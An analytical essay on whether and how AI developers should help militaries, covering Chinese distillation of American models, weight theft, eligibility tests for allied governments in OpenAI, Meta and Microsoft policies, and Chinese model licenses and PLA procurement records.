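On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is "the core—not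 merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

Chinese companies almost certainly distill American models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarizes a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in which China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied it, but Chinese researchers have described the practice in print. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, including a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to generate training material for the company's Qwen models.

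It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of tokens or exchanges a company copied doesn't show how much they improved its model.

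In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, used figures that Anthropic had published in February to try to estimate the improvement. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter much. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million would together come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a training set that Lambert's own team had used for one stage of its work. He thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve a model but wasn't the crucial factor. It doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing on tasks and has to generate its own attempts.

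Lambert also doubts the advisory's charge that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, similarly thinks Chinese progress would continue if Chinese companies lost access to American models.

The skeptics better explain how the copied data improves a model, so "core" looks like an exaggeration. Even so, distillation can partly undo a developer's refusal. If Claude declines to design a munition, there is no design to copy, but a Chinese company can still copy Claude's skill at coding and data analysis, which munitions engineers also need. That company then decides which requests its new model will refuse.

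The agencies advised American developers to detect suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky because a developer that suspects the wrong customer might give an honest engineer worse advice without the engineer knowing.

### Stolen weights and stolen designs

Theft of a model's weights would be a more complete failure than distillation, because the thief would get the whole model and could remove its safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets are not the same as weights, but the case shows that a developer has to worry about its own staff as well as outsiders. Refusing an army's business is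 not enough to keep a model from that army if the weights are poorly guarded.

An enemy can obtain a finished weapon design without access to the model. The Army laboratory will store drawings, test results and software on its own systems and share them with the contractors who make the parts. An ally that buys the munition may lose its copy of the documents, and an enemy may recover a munition from a battlefield and take it apart.

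Faster research also makes theft more useful. Suppose the Army laboratory and the Chinese institute start work on the munition on the same day. Without a model, both finish in 24 months, and a stolen American design arrives too late to save the institute any time. If a model lets the Army finish in 8 months and a spy takes the design at once, the institute could skip up to 16 months of its own work, although it would still have to learn to manufacture the weapon. The developer would have indirectly given the institute almost the same help it had refused.

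A developer that helps the Army is more directly responsible for a leak of the resulting design than for any other leak, because the design would not have existed so early without the developer's help. The security of the laboratory and its contractors therefore matters as much as the Army's intentions.

### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that access rules miss a larger problem. Commercial models, they say, spread military capability because of the data developers train them on, whatever the usage policy permits. The paper covers intelligence, surveillance and target selection rather than weapons design.

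AI companies train their models on personal data, some of it scraped from the internet and some bought from brokers. Armies can use such data to decide whom to watch or kill. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems relied on it in Gaza, and Khlaaf and colleagues treat them as a precedent, although neither is a general-purpose model like Claude or GPT. Models retain some of the personal data they were trained on, and researchers have shown that users can extract some of it through ordinary access, without the weights. Khlaaf and colleagues found no reliable way to prevent this. They conclude that neither keeping weights secret nor regulating models by the computing power used to train them will keep targeting ability from an adversary. They also think that attention to CBRN weapons has distracted policymakers from these uses.

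The paper is right that a ban on military use does little once an adversary has access, and that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough. Its argument connecting personal data to targeting is weaker. To strike someone, an army needs to know where the person is now, and a model trained months ago won't contain that information. A government can also buy or steal personal data directly, so the paper would need to show how much a commercial model adds. An adversary that extracts some of a model's training data, or imitates some of its behavior, also doesn't gain all of the original's capabilities.

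Khlaaf and colleagues recommend removing personal data from training sets and extending American export limits on such data to models trained on it. They also want governments to assess whether armies could have their own models, built without commercial ones. A separate military model would have fewer users and so be easier to confine, though Khlaaf and colleagues concede that anyone who could observe its outputs might still extract information. An army that gave up commercial models would also lose much of their usefulness, since private companies have spent far more on them than it could.

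The paper implies that an AI developer helping with the munition can't tell from its Army contract alone whether that help can be kept from a rival. If the developer sells a similar model to the public, the ability to do much of the work is already on the market.

### Delay when denial fails

William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Pomfret and Pang that he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". Lambert also thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely. But a refusal can be worthwhile even if it only delays a rival, which is the reasoning behind state controls on chips.

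By a rough calculation, an eight-month lag in models would delay a rival's munition by about five months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose the Chinese institute starts its munition on the same day as the Army and gets an equally good model eight months later. It completes a third of the work unaided in those eight months, then does the rest at triple speed in a little over five. It finishes after about 13 months, and the Army after 8.

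A five-month delay could matter a great deal if a war began during it, or if the Army used the time to build a defense against the same weapon. Otherwise, it might achieve nothing. The delay would recur with each new weapon for as long as the Chinese model stayed behind.

But the eight-month lag doesn't measure the effect of access limits. China's developers also have fewer advanced chips, and their models might be eight months behind even if Anthropic sold to everyone. Measuring the effect would require comparing the present lag with the lag if Chinese companies could buy freely.

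The first requirement is a reliable measure of the lag. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was only about two months behind American models. CAISI included non-public questions, which a developer can't train on in advance, and chose its tests before seeing the results. It then gave each model a single ability score and each question a difficulty score to find when American models had reached the same level.

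The next test would compare how far Chinese models lag before and after a developer closes a route. If distillation is the main reason China has kept up, Chinese models should fall further behind once access becomes harder, especially in skills they had been copying, such as coding with agents. If they keep pace, the skeptics are right. Changes in chip supply over the same months would confuse the result, so comparing the copied skills with others would be more informative than looking at the overall trend.

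Neither measure is strong evidence about weapons. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a set of hacking tasks, while the top American models averaged 76 percent. Moonshot, the company accused of distilling Fable 5, was thus still far behind in a skill with obvious military uses, but the gap in munitions engineering could be larger or smaller.

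The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which similar teams of engineers worked on the same unclassified design problem, some with the best American model, some with the best Chinese model and some with neither. The difference in time between the first two groups would show how much having to use a Chinese model delays an institute. If the delay were only a few days on a project of several months, a developer could no longer use it to justify refusing to help the institute.

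## Who counts as an ally

A developer that keeps its help from rivals also has to decide who is not a rival. American developers usually call the states they will help allies or democracies, and they mix at least six tests under those words:

- Treaty alliance: has the United States promised by treaty to defend the country?
- Democratic government: can voters remove the government in genuine elections?
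- Respect for rights and law: does the government obey its courts, let others oversee its security services and follow the laws of war?
- Home state: does the developer answer to this government's laws? In a looser version, a foreign state passes if the home government approves of helping it.
- Strategic usefulness: does the country host bases, share intelligence or stand in a rival's way?
- Commercial interest: does the country buy the developer's products or invest in the company?

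Canada does well on every test except the strict version of the home-state test. Other states pass one test and fail another. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Turkey stayed in the alliance through several military coups. NATO has no procedure for expelling a member that stops being a democracy.

The tests are also evidence of different things. A state's record on rights and law is the most relevant evidence of how it would use a guided munition. Elections are weaker evidence, because voters may not care what their army does to foreigners, and a country's wealth doesn't indicate whom it would bomb. A treaty shows whom the United States might have to fight beside, which affects how much the munition would deter.

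### OpenAI's eligibility criteria

In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI uses every test except commercial interest. It treats the United States separately, as its home jurisdiction, and doesn't apply the criteria it sets for other governments. For those governments, "alliance or partner status is not enough on its own". A treaty isn't necessary either, because partners can also qualify.

OpenAI acknowledges that some important allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It names none of them, though the Gulf monarchies are obvious candidates. For such states, OpenAI says, "strategic alignment may matter, but it should not decide the question by itself". It will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, human rights, oversight, the strength of the country's legal and accountability frameworks, and the risks of the particular deployment.

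OpenAI does not weight these factors or set a minimum for any of them, so a monarchy with a bad record on all the other factors could still qualify for a low-risk project. This flexibility is defensible, because helping a ministry patch hospital software is very different from helping it build a munition. But because of it, nobody outside OpenAI can predict how the company would answer the Gulf ministry's request for help with the munition.

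It is also unclear whom a state must be aligned with. If OpenAI means the United States, strategic alignment is hard to distinguish from the partner status it has just called insufficient. If OpenAI means a balance of power that favors democracies, an autocracy could qualify by opposing China.

OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, "including when that work supports the cause of democratic accountability". Read literally, this makes support for accountability an example of acceptable work rather than a condition, which is probably looser than OpenAI intended. Writing "where" instead of "including when" would have made it a condition. OpenAI adds that it will refuse uses that conflict with its principles, whoever the partner is.

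OpenAI applies the criteria itself, although it earns money from the governments it approves. It promises "a set process" for producing recommendations but does not say who makes them, who can overrule them or whether a rejected government can appeal. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave OpenAI some outside help in drawing up the principles, and the company also held listening sessions with its staff.

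OpenAI compares the process to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. Courts in common law countries generally publish their important judgments so people can cite and criticize them. OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company", which apparently means its own employees, where legal and security obligations allow. If it refused the Gulf ministry, the ministry could not find out whether OpenAI had accepted a similar neighbor. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some decisions secret, since publishing them might reveal a classified program, but it could still publish a list of eligible countries.

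OpenAI is vague about how a government can lose its eligibility. "Sustained or systemic misalignment with a partner" may lead the company to narrow, suspend or end the partnership, or to reassess the partner's eligibility. The words "sustained or systemic" suggest that a single atrocity might not be enough, and "may" does not require OpenAI to act. The rule appears to cover the United States too, but OpenAI has not explained how far American democracy would have to decline before the company reconsidered the partnership.

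### Meta's list of countries

Meta has published a list. Tech.co's *Meta Pushes Llama AI to Promote National and Global Security* (2024) reported in November 2024 that the company was making its Llama models available to the US government and associated organizations. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, described the later additions in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). The full list is:

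- From November 2024: the United States, followed by Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These five countries share intelligence in a partnership called the Five Eyes.
- From September 2025: France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO institutions and European Union institutions.

Kaplan calls the countries added in 2025 "key US democratic allies", a phrase that combines the treaty and democracy tests. All ten countries are democracies, and the United States has a working defense treaty with eight of the other nine. The exception is New Zealand. The United States suspended its defense commitment there in 1986, after New Zealand turned away ships that might have carried nuclear weapons.

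Alliance and democracy don't explain why Meta chose Italy but not Spain, Norway or the Netherlands, which are also democratic allies. The word "key" seems to matter more. Four of the five countries added in 2025 belong to the G7 group of large, rich democracies, whose other members are the United States, Britain and Canada. Large allies are both the most useful to Washington and the biggest markets, so the list doesn't show which consideration mattered more to Meta. The American government also has a say, because Meta will consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government".

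Kaplan doesn't separate weapons research from other military work. His most detailed example, a pilot project to help the US Army repair equipment faster, is mild. But he also mentions "mission-specific capabilities", and Meta's partners in supplying these governments include the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril.

OpenAI and Meta both say they support allied democracies, but the countries they name differ slightly. By July 2026, OpenAI's partners in cyber defense included Poland and the Netherlands, which Meta had not named. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Italy or New Zealand. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was listing existing partnerships, not every country it would accept.

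### Cyber defense for NATO and Ukraine

OpenAI gives allied governments access to its cybersecurity models through a program called Daybreak. In April 2026 it briefed federal agencies, state governments and the other Five Eyes countries on its cybersecurity model at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. By late May OpenAI had a separate procedure for governments, and the Korean news site DigitalToday reported that South Korea and Japan were joining after the United States and Canada. Korean agencies still needed authorization to use the tools.

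By July, OpenAI had also made agreements with Australia, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, and it described a separate partnership with Britain. In June, it expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for selected American and allied organizations working on public health and biodefense.

NATO took longer. In March, Techzine reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was considering a contract for the alliance's unclassified networks. Altman had first suggested that the deal might cover all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the agency that runs NATO's communications was giving the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, though this heavy use doesn't show how much safer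 the networks have become.

*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes more informative results from other agencies. The EU's cybersecurity agency and its emergency response team used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. Polish researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the researchers confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

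Unlike a better munition, which helps only the army that has it, this work can help anyone who owns MikroTik equipment. Once the company publishes a fix, owners in Russia and China can install it too, so Poland gains security without making its rivals less secure.

A flaw found during defensive cyber work can become a weapon if whoever finds it keeps it secret. At Crossed Swords, an exercise organized by a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that can include attacks. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to authorized work by vetted defenders. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided access into two tiers to give approved defenders capabilities suited to their work. The tiers distinguish only between kinds of cyber work, so a country's place in Daybreak is poor evidence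 that OpenAI would help its army with missiles.

OpenAI evidently does not require a U.S. defense treaty with a country before offering its government this kind of help. On September 23, it offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, working with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, though no treaty commits the United States to defend Ukraine. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents the year before, including attacks on hospitals and power companies.

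But the offer covered neither the Ukrainian army nor its weapons. A developer that considered only how a weapon was likely to be used might make Ukraine one of the first countries it helped with a guided munition, because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion. The announcement gives no reason for the limit. OpenAI may have worried about Russia's response or about designs being captured on the battlefield, or Ukraine may not have asked for more.

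### Six hard cases

OpenAI's choice of South Korea doesn't show which test a developer really uses. South Korea is a democracy, a treaty ally with a rival next door, and one of OpenAI's ten biggest markets by weekly users, so OpenAI could have chosen it for any of these reasons. The states in the table below make it easier to tell the tests apart. The entries are rough judgments, and the home-state column uses the looser version of the test because none of these countries is home to the American developers.

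| State | Treaty alliance | Democratic government | Rights and law | Home government's approval | Strategic usefulness | Commercial interest | What seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | No | No | Poor | Yes, for OpenAI's data center | High: bases and energy | Very high: investment | Commercial interest, with Washington's approval |
| Israel | No | Yes, for its citizens | Disputed; serious allegations over Gaza and the West Bank | Yes | High: intelligence and military technology | Some | A rule about conduct, for one military unit |
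| Turkey | Yes | Weak | Poor | Mixed since it bought Russian air defenses | High: controls entry to the Black Sea | Some | No published decision |
| Hungary under Viktor Orbán | Yes | Weak | Weak; the EU withheld funds | Yes, under Trump | Some: a vote in NATO | Low | No published decision |
| India | No | Elections, with weaker checks | Mixed | Yes, as a partner | High: a counterweight to China | High: a huge market | No published decision |
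| Ukraine | No | Elected, but postponed elections in wartime | Mixed | Yes, for some aid | High: fighting Russia | Low | Need and strategic usefulness, for civilian cyber defense |

The treaty and democracy tests give nearly opposite answers. A developer that helped only treaty allies would accept Turkey and Hungary and turn away the other four. A developer that helped only democracies would probably accept Israel, India and Ukraine, and have doubts about Turkey and Hungary. Almost all six states are strategically useful, so a developer could easily justify helping most of them on that ground, but it would have little basis for choosing between them.

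Both the treaty and democracy tests exclude the Gulf states, yet American developers have done a lot of business there. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi. It was the first partnership in the company's "OpenAI for Countries" program, which OpenAI called "rooted in democratic values". The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a monarchy without political parties or a free press, and V-Dem classes it as a closed autocracy, the same category as China.

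OpenAI's explanation of the program, published the same month, suggests how it reconciled the two. OpenAI wanted an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and offered to support countries that would rather build on "democratic AI rails" than on authoritarian ones. "Democratic" describes where the technology comes from, so an autocracy can join the coalition by buying American technology. Partner countries also commit to investing in OpenAI's data centers in the United States. OpenAI developed the UAE agreement in close coordination with the US government and thanked President Trump for making it possible. Commercial interest and the US government's approval explain the UAE's inclusion much better than its form of government does.

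One of OpenAI's partners in the data center project was G42, an Emirati AI company. According to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who also runs the country's national security and intelligence services. In such a state, it is hard to do business with a company without also doing business with the government. The data center isn't a weapons contract, though, and OpenAI wrote its stricter eligibility criteria fourteen months later.

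Anthropic took Gulf money despite its more developed argument about democracies. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reported that a message from Amodei to his staff leaked in July 2025. The Intercept quotes it at length from Wired, which obtained it. Amodei's reason for taking the money was that Anthropic would gain "a very large benefit" from it. He conceded that Gulf investment would benefit "dictators" and give them some soft power over the company, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a communications problem created by commentators who misunderstood the issues.

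Gulf state funds soon invested in Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported in September that Anthropic had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company that Tahnoun also chairs, joined rounds of $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May.

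Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that this made Anthropic's case against authoritarian AI look cynical. That goes too far, because selling a minority stake to a monarchy is much less dangerous than giving its army a weapon design, and The Intercept itself says the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited. Amodei could also argue that Anthropic needs the capital to stay ahead of China. But that argument would rest more on China's threat to the United States than on China's lack of elections, since the UAE has no democratic government either.

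The investment matters more if the investor later asks for military help. Suppose the Gulf ministry that wants the munition belongs to a state that owns part of the developer. The developer would then have a financial reason to find its own shareholder eligible. The ministry would fail the treaty and democracy tests and do badly on rights. It would do well on strategic usefulness and commercial interest, but neither shows whether it would use the munition justly.

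### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft used a different kind of test for Israel. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which works in military intelligence.

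Smith relied on a rule against helping with mass surveillance of civilians, which he said Microsoft had applied "in every country around the world". He did not decide whether Israel was an ally or a democracy. The rule applies regardless of who the customer is, and Microsoft could apply it to one unit without cutting off the whole country. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* explains that the Defense Ministry remained a customer for software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft also kept helping Israel defend its networks.

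A supplier can enforce a rule about conduct only if it learns about the conduct. Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, it examined its own business records rather than the ministry's data. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* reports that an earlier review had cleared the company partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. Without the newspaper's reporting, the unit might well have kept its Microsoft services.

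Microsoft probably did not act on principle alone. IHRB points out that the data was on servers in Europe, which exposed the company to EU law. Staff and shareholders were also putting pressure on Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* describes it as the cloud giant most vulnerable to protests over Israel, and the only one of the three largest without a special agreement with the Israeli government and Defense Ministry. These pressures help explain why Microsoft acted when it did, though its rule about surveillance determined which services it cut off.

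Microsoft notes reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so the effect on the unit may have been small. Outsiders can't tell exactly what the unit lost. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, complained that Microsoft had neither fully disclosed its findings nor explained which services it had suspended. Microsoft has since promised better reviews before it signs national security contracts.

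### Turkey, Hungary and India

Neither Meta's list nor OpenAI's announcements of cyber partnerships name Turkey, Hungary or India. These countries may not have asked, or may have private agreements, so their absence doesn't mean the companies refused them. OpenAI's work with NATO protects networks that all members share, so Turkey and Hungary benefit from it indirectly.

A country's treaty alliances are a poor guide to how it will use its weapons. In 2019 Turkey, a NATO member, attacked Kurdish-led fighters in northern Syria who had been the United States' main partners against the Islamic State. If an AI developer had helped Turkey develop a munition faster because of its NATO membership, that munition might have killed people the United States was supporting.

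The treaty and democracy tests can quickly diverge, as they did for Hungary. It joined NATO in 1999 as a new democracy and has remained a member, but V-Dem later reclassified it as an electoral autocracy under Orbán. A developer that relied on the treaty would have had no reason to reconsider Hungary's status, while one that relied on democracy would have had to review it regularly and be ready to readmit the country if a new government restored the independence of the courts and the press.

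India would be a good candidate under a test of strategic usefulness, because it is large and has a disputed border with China. But it buys Russian weapons and makes the BrahMos cruise missile in a joint venture with Russia. A developer that helped India with a munition would have to consider whether Russian engineers might see the design. None of the six tests measures how well a state keeps secrets.

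## How the same reasoning looks from other countries

A Chinese developer that helped only its own country's allies would choose very different customers from an American one. It would see the Chinese institute that wants the guided munition as on its own side and the US Army laboratory as a rival. A strict treaty test would leave it few foreign customers, since China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea.

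### The exchange-of-roles test

One can test whether a reason depends on who gives it by stating it without naming any country and asking whether one could still object when a rival in the same position acts on it. For example, a Chinese developer that follows the rule "help your own side's weapons research, because the other side will advance anyway" helps the institute and refuses the Army laboratory.

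The Chinese developer would have good evidence that the United States will advance anyway. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis by Zhang Aoran, collects much of it from American announcements and news reports. More than 1.3 million people used the Department of War's AI platform within five months of its launch. The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise the budget of a working group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion.

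The American developer could object that the Chinese developer is helping the wrong side, but nothing in the rule makes either side wrong, so the objection needs some other basis.

This doesn't make the rule incoherent. In a trial, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer work for opposing sides, and neither thinks the other is wrong to do so. An American developer could likewise accept that its Chinese counterpart is right to help the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and still support limits on chip sales to make that work harder. It would only have to stop claiming that the Chinese company is behaving badly. Amodei could hardly do that, because he presents AI controlled by autocracies as a danger to everyone's freedom. The comparison with a trial also makes the rule look better than it is. The public benefits when both lawyers do their best because a court has a judge. Two armies have no judge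 over them, and if both accelerate, each may end up less secure.

Following the rule also helps make its factual premise true. In March 2026 there were reports that the Department of War was discussing AI tools that could search China's power grids for weaknesses. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) includes a justification from a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". According to MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026), the Chinese spokeswoman replied that American cyberattacks on China's infrastructure had begun before AI.

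China's official position is also close to the rule. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government promised that weapons would stay under human control and that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". But in the same sentence as the second promise, it said it would modernize its forces in line with "global military revolution trends", among other things. A government that arms to keep up with other armies is in an arms race. Mokry (2025) observes in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that China embraces transparency only selectively, so outsiders also can't easily check the promise.

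### Judging governments by type or conduct

American developers can answer that their real criterion is how a government is chosen or how it behaves, and that "ally" is only shorthand for that. Either criterion gives the same result whichever country's developer applies it. A Chinese developer that adopted the rule "help only governments that voters can remove" would have to refuse the PLA, because China is a one-party state. An American developer could then criticize a Chinese one that helped the PLA for breaking a rule that both could follow.

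This answer works, but it depends almost entirely on one premise of the argument for helping democratic militaries, which is that voters, courts and a free press restrain their governments. A Chinese company can't say that about its own government, though it can say as easily as an American one that its rival will get military AI anyway.

A developer that decides whom to help by regime type has to apply that test to friendly countries too. If the Gulf ministry belongs to a closed autocracy such as the United Arab Emirates, the developer must refuse it for the same reason that it refuses the Chinese institute. If it helps the ministry anyway, it is choosing based on which side a country is on. The same test applies to treaty allies that become more autocratic, and to the United States itself.

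A developer that judges militaries by their conduct must act when an ally behaves badly, even if the ally remains a democracy. On February 28, 2026, an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. Zhang cites an Associated Press report in which an American official said the United States had "very likely" carried out the strike, though no independent organization had been able to investigate at the site. He adds that the public evidence doesn't show that an AI system caused the school to be hit.

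One strike doesn't prove that an army uses its weapons unjustly. But a developer that judges by conduct would want to know whether the target information was out of date, whether the military investigated honestly, and what it changed afterward. The developer would also need to decide in advance which answers would end its help, or it would be tempted to excuse whatever the ally does. It could withdraw only part of its help, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. If a Chinese missile had hit a school, the developer would probably count it as evidence against the Chinese army, so it has to count an American missile the same way.

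Good conduct must also count in a rival's favor, and Chinese officials are more willing to argue about conduct than about regimes. In the white paper they reject the regime test outright, opposing "drawing ideological lines" in the governance of military AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a defense ministry spokesman, asked about American operations in Venezuela and Iran, criticized the use of AI to violate other nations' sovereignty. He also opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance", which is close to the "robust military superiority" that Amodei wants for democracies.

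A fair comparison of conduct would be unflattering to both the United States and China. The United States used force in both Venezuela and Iran in early 2026, while China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But China threatens to take Taiwan by force and has imprisoned Uyghurs at home on a huge scale. The Chinese government's principles for arms exports include not interfering in a recipient's internal affairs, so under those principles repression at home would apparently not count against a country. The United States and China would still disagree, but about facts that people in other countries, such as Brazil or India, could also examine.

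American officials often warn that Chinese law can force companies to help the state, including its military. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Chinese commentators also turned this accusation around, asking how far anyone could trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* calls the contradiction real, but notes that it suits Beijing to present American AI governance as chaotic. American developers can still answer that Anthropic was able to sue its government and won one of its two cases, though the strength of that answer depends on the independence of American courts.

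Some Chinese scholarship is less partisan. In Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, a scholar named Jiang warns that the Pentagon's demands could fuel a global arms race. Zhang finds drawbacks in both Anthropic's position and the Pentagon's. He warns against treating the competition as a simple contest for leadership, because both armies want faster decisions and risk losing control of them. He says far less about who oversees the PLA, the question an American defender of the regime test would most want him to answer.

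### What Chinese licenses forbid

Some Chinese developers have stricter written terms on military use than American developers do. DeepSeek's license (2023), later attached to its V3 model, forbids using the model "for military use in any way". MiniMax forbids using its M3 model, released in 2026, to support "any military purpose". Neither company makes an exception for China, so these terms would bar all four requesters from using the models to develop the munition.

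Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, combined the two kinds of rule. *The ChatGLM2-6B License*, by the ChatGLM2-6B Model Team, bans all military purposes, and its English text also forbids acts that may undermine "China's national security and national unity". The Chinese text leaves out the country's name, perhaps because a Chinese reader would not need it. A Taiwanese official who used the model to draft a speech for independence could break the second rule even if the speech had no military purpose.

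Zhipu's newer terms are looser. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists the MIT License, which puts no limits on use, for one of Zhipu's 2026 models. DeepSeek chose the same license for its R1 model in 2025. The terms for DeepSeek's online services (DeepSeek, 2026) don't mention the military, though they prohibit "dangerous purposes" and use by anyone on an applicable sanctions list. Those terms cover a different product from DeepSeek's 2023 license, so they don't show that the company withdrew its earlier ban.

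A license's ban on military use is weak evidence of how a company treats its own country's military. Meta's terms did not stop Chinese military researchers from adapting Llama, though Meta objected publicly. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military use of its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it approves, disapproves or thinks it unsafe to answer.

### Purchasing records and American allegations

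The PLA has asked for these models by name. Besides the dozen or so tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, Reuters found one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes further records, which two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November. In May 2026 a military project required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on a network without internet access and help write software and build AI agents. If the project used MiniMax's M3, it would break the company's license. In July a notice specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber training range.

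These records show what the military wanted to buy, but not what it received or whether any developer agreed to help. The PLA can pay another firm to adapt an open-weight model without involving the developer. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that private companies had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. A tender that names Qwen is therefore not good evidence of a partnership with Alibaba. American companies also use Chinese models without involving the developers. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support and told the House committees that it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

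There is a little evidence about weapons research in particular. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential to provide new methods for aeronautical research. He didn't say how much time it saved. In operational planning, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The US Army makes a similar claim about its own planning tool, COA-GPT. Some Chinese military researchers found that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones and that its V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

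US officials make stronger accusations and publish less evidence for them. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Fortune (2026). Tencent has been on the list since 2025 and is trying to be removed. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* notes that the list bars companies from American defense contracts and now includes private firms that few people would consider defense companies.

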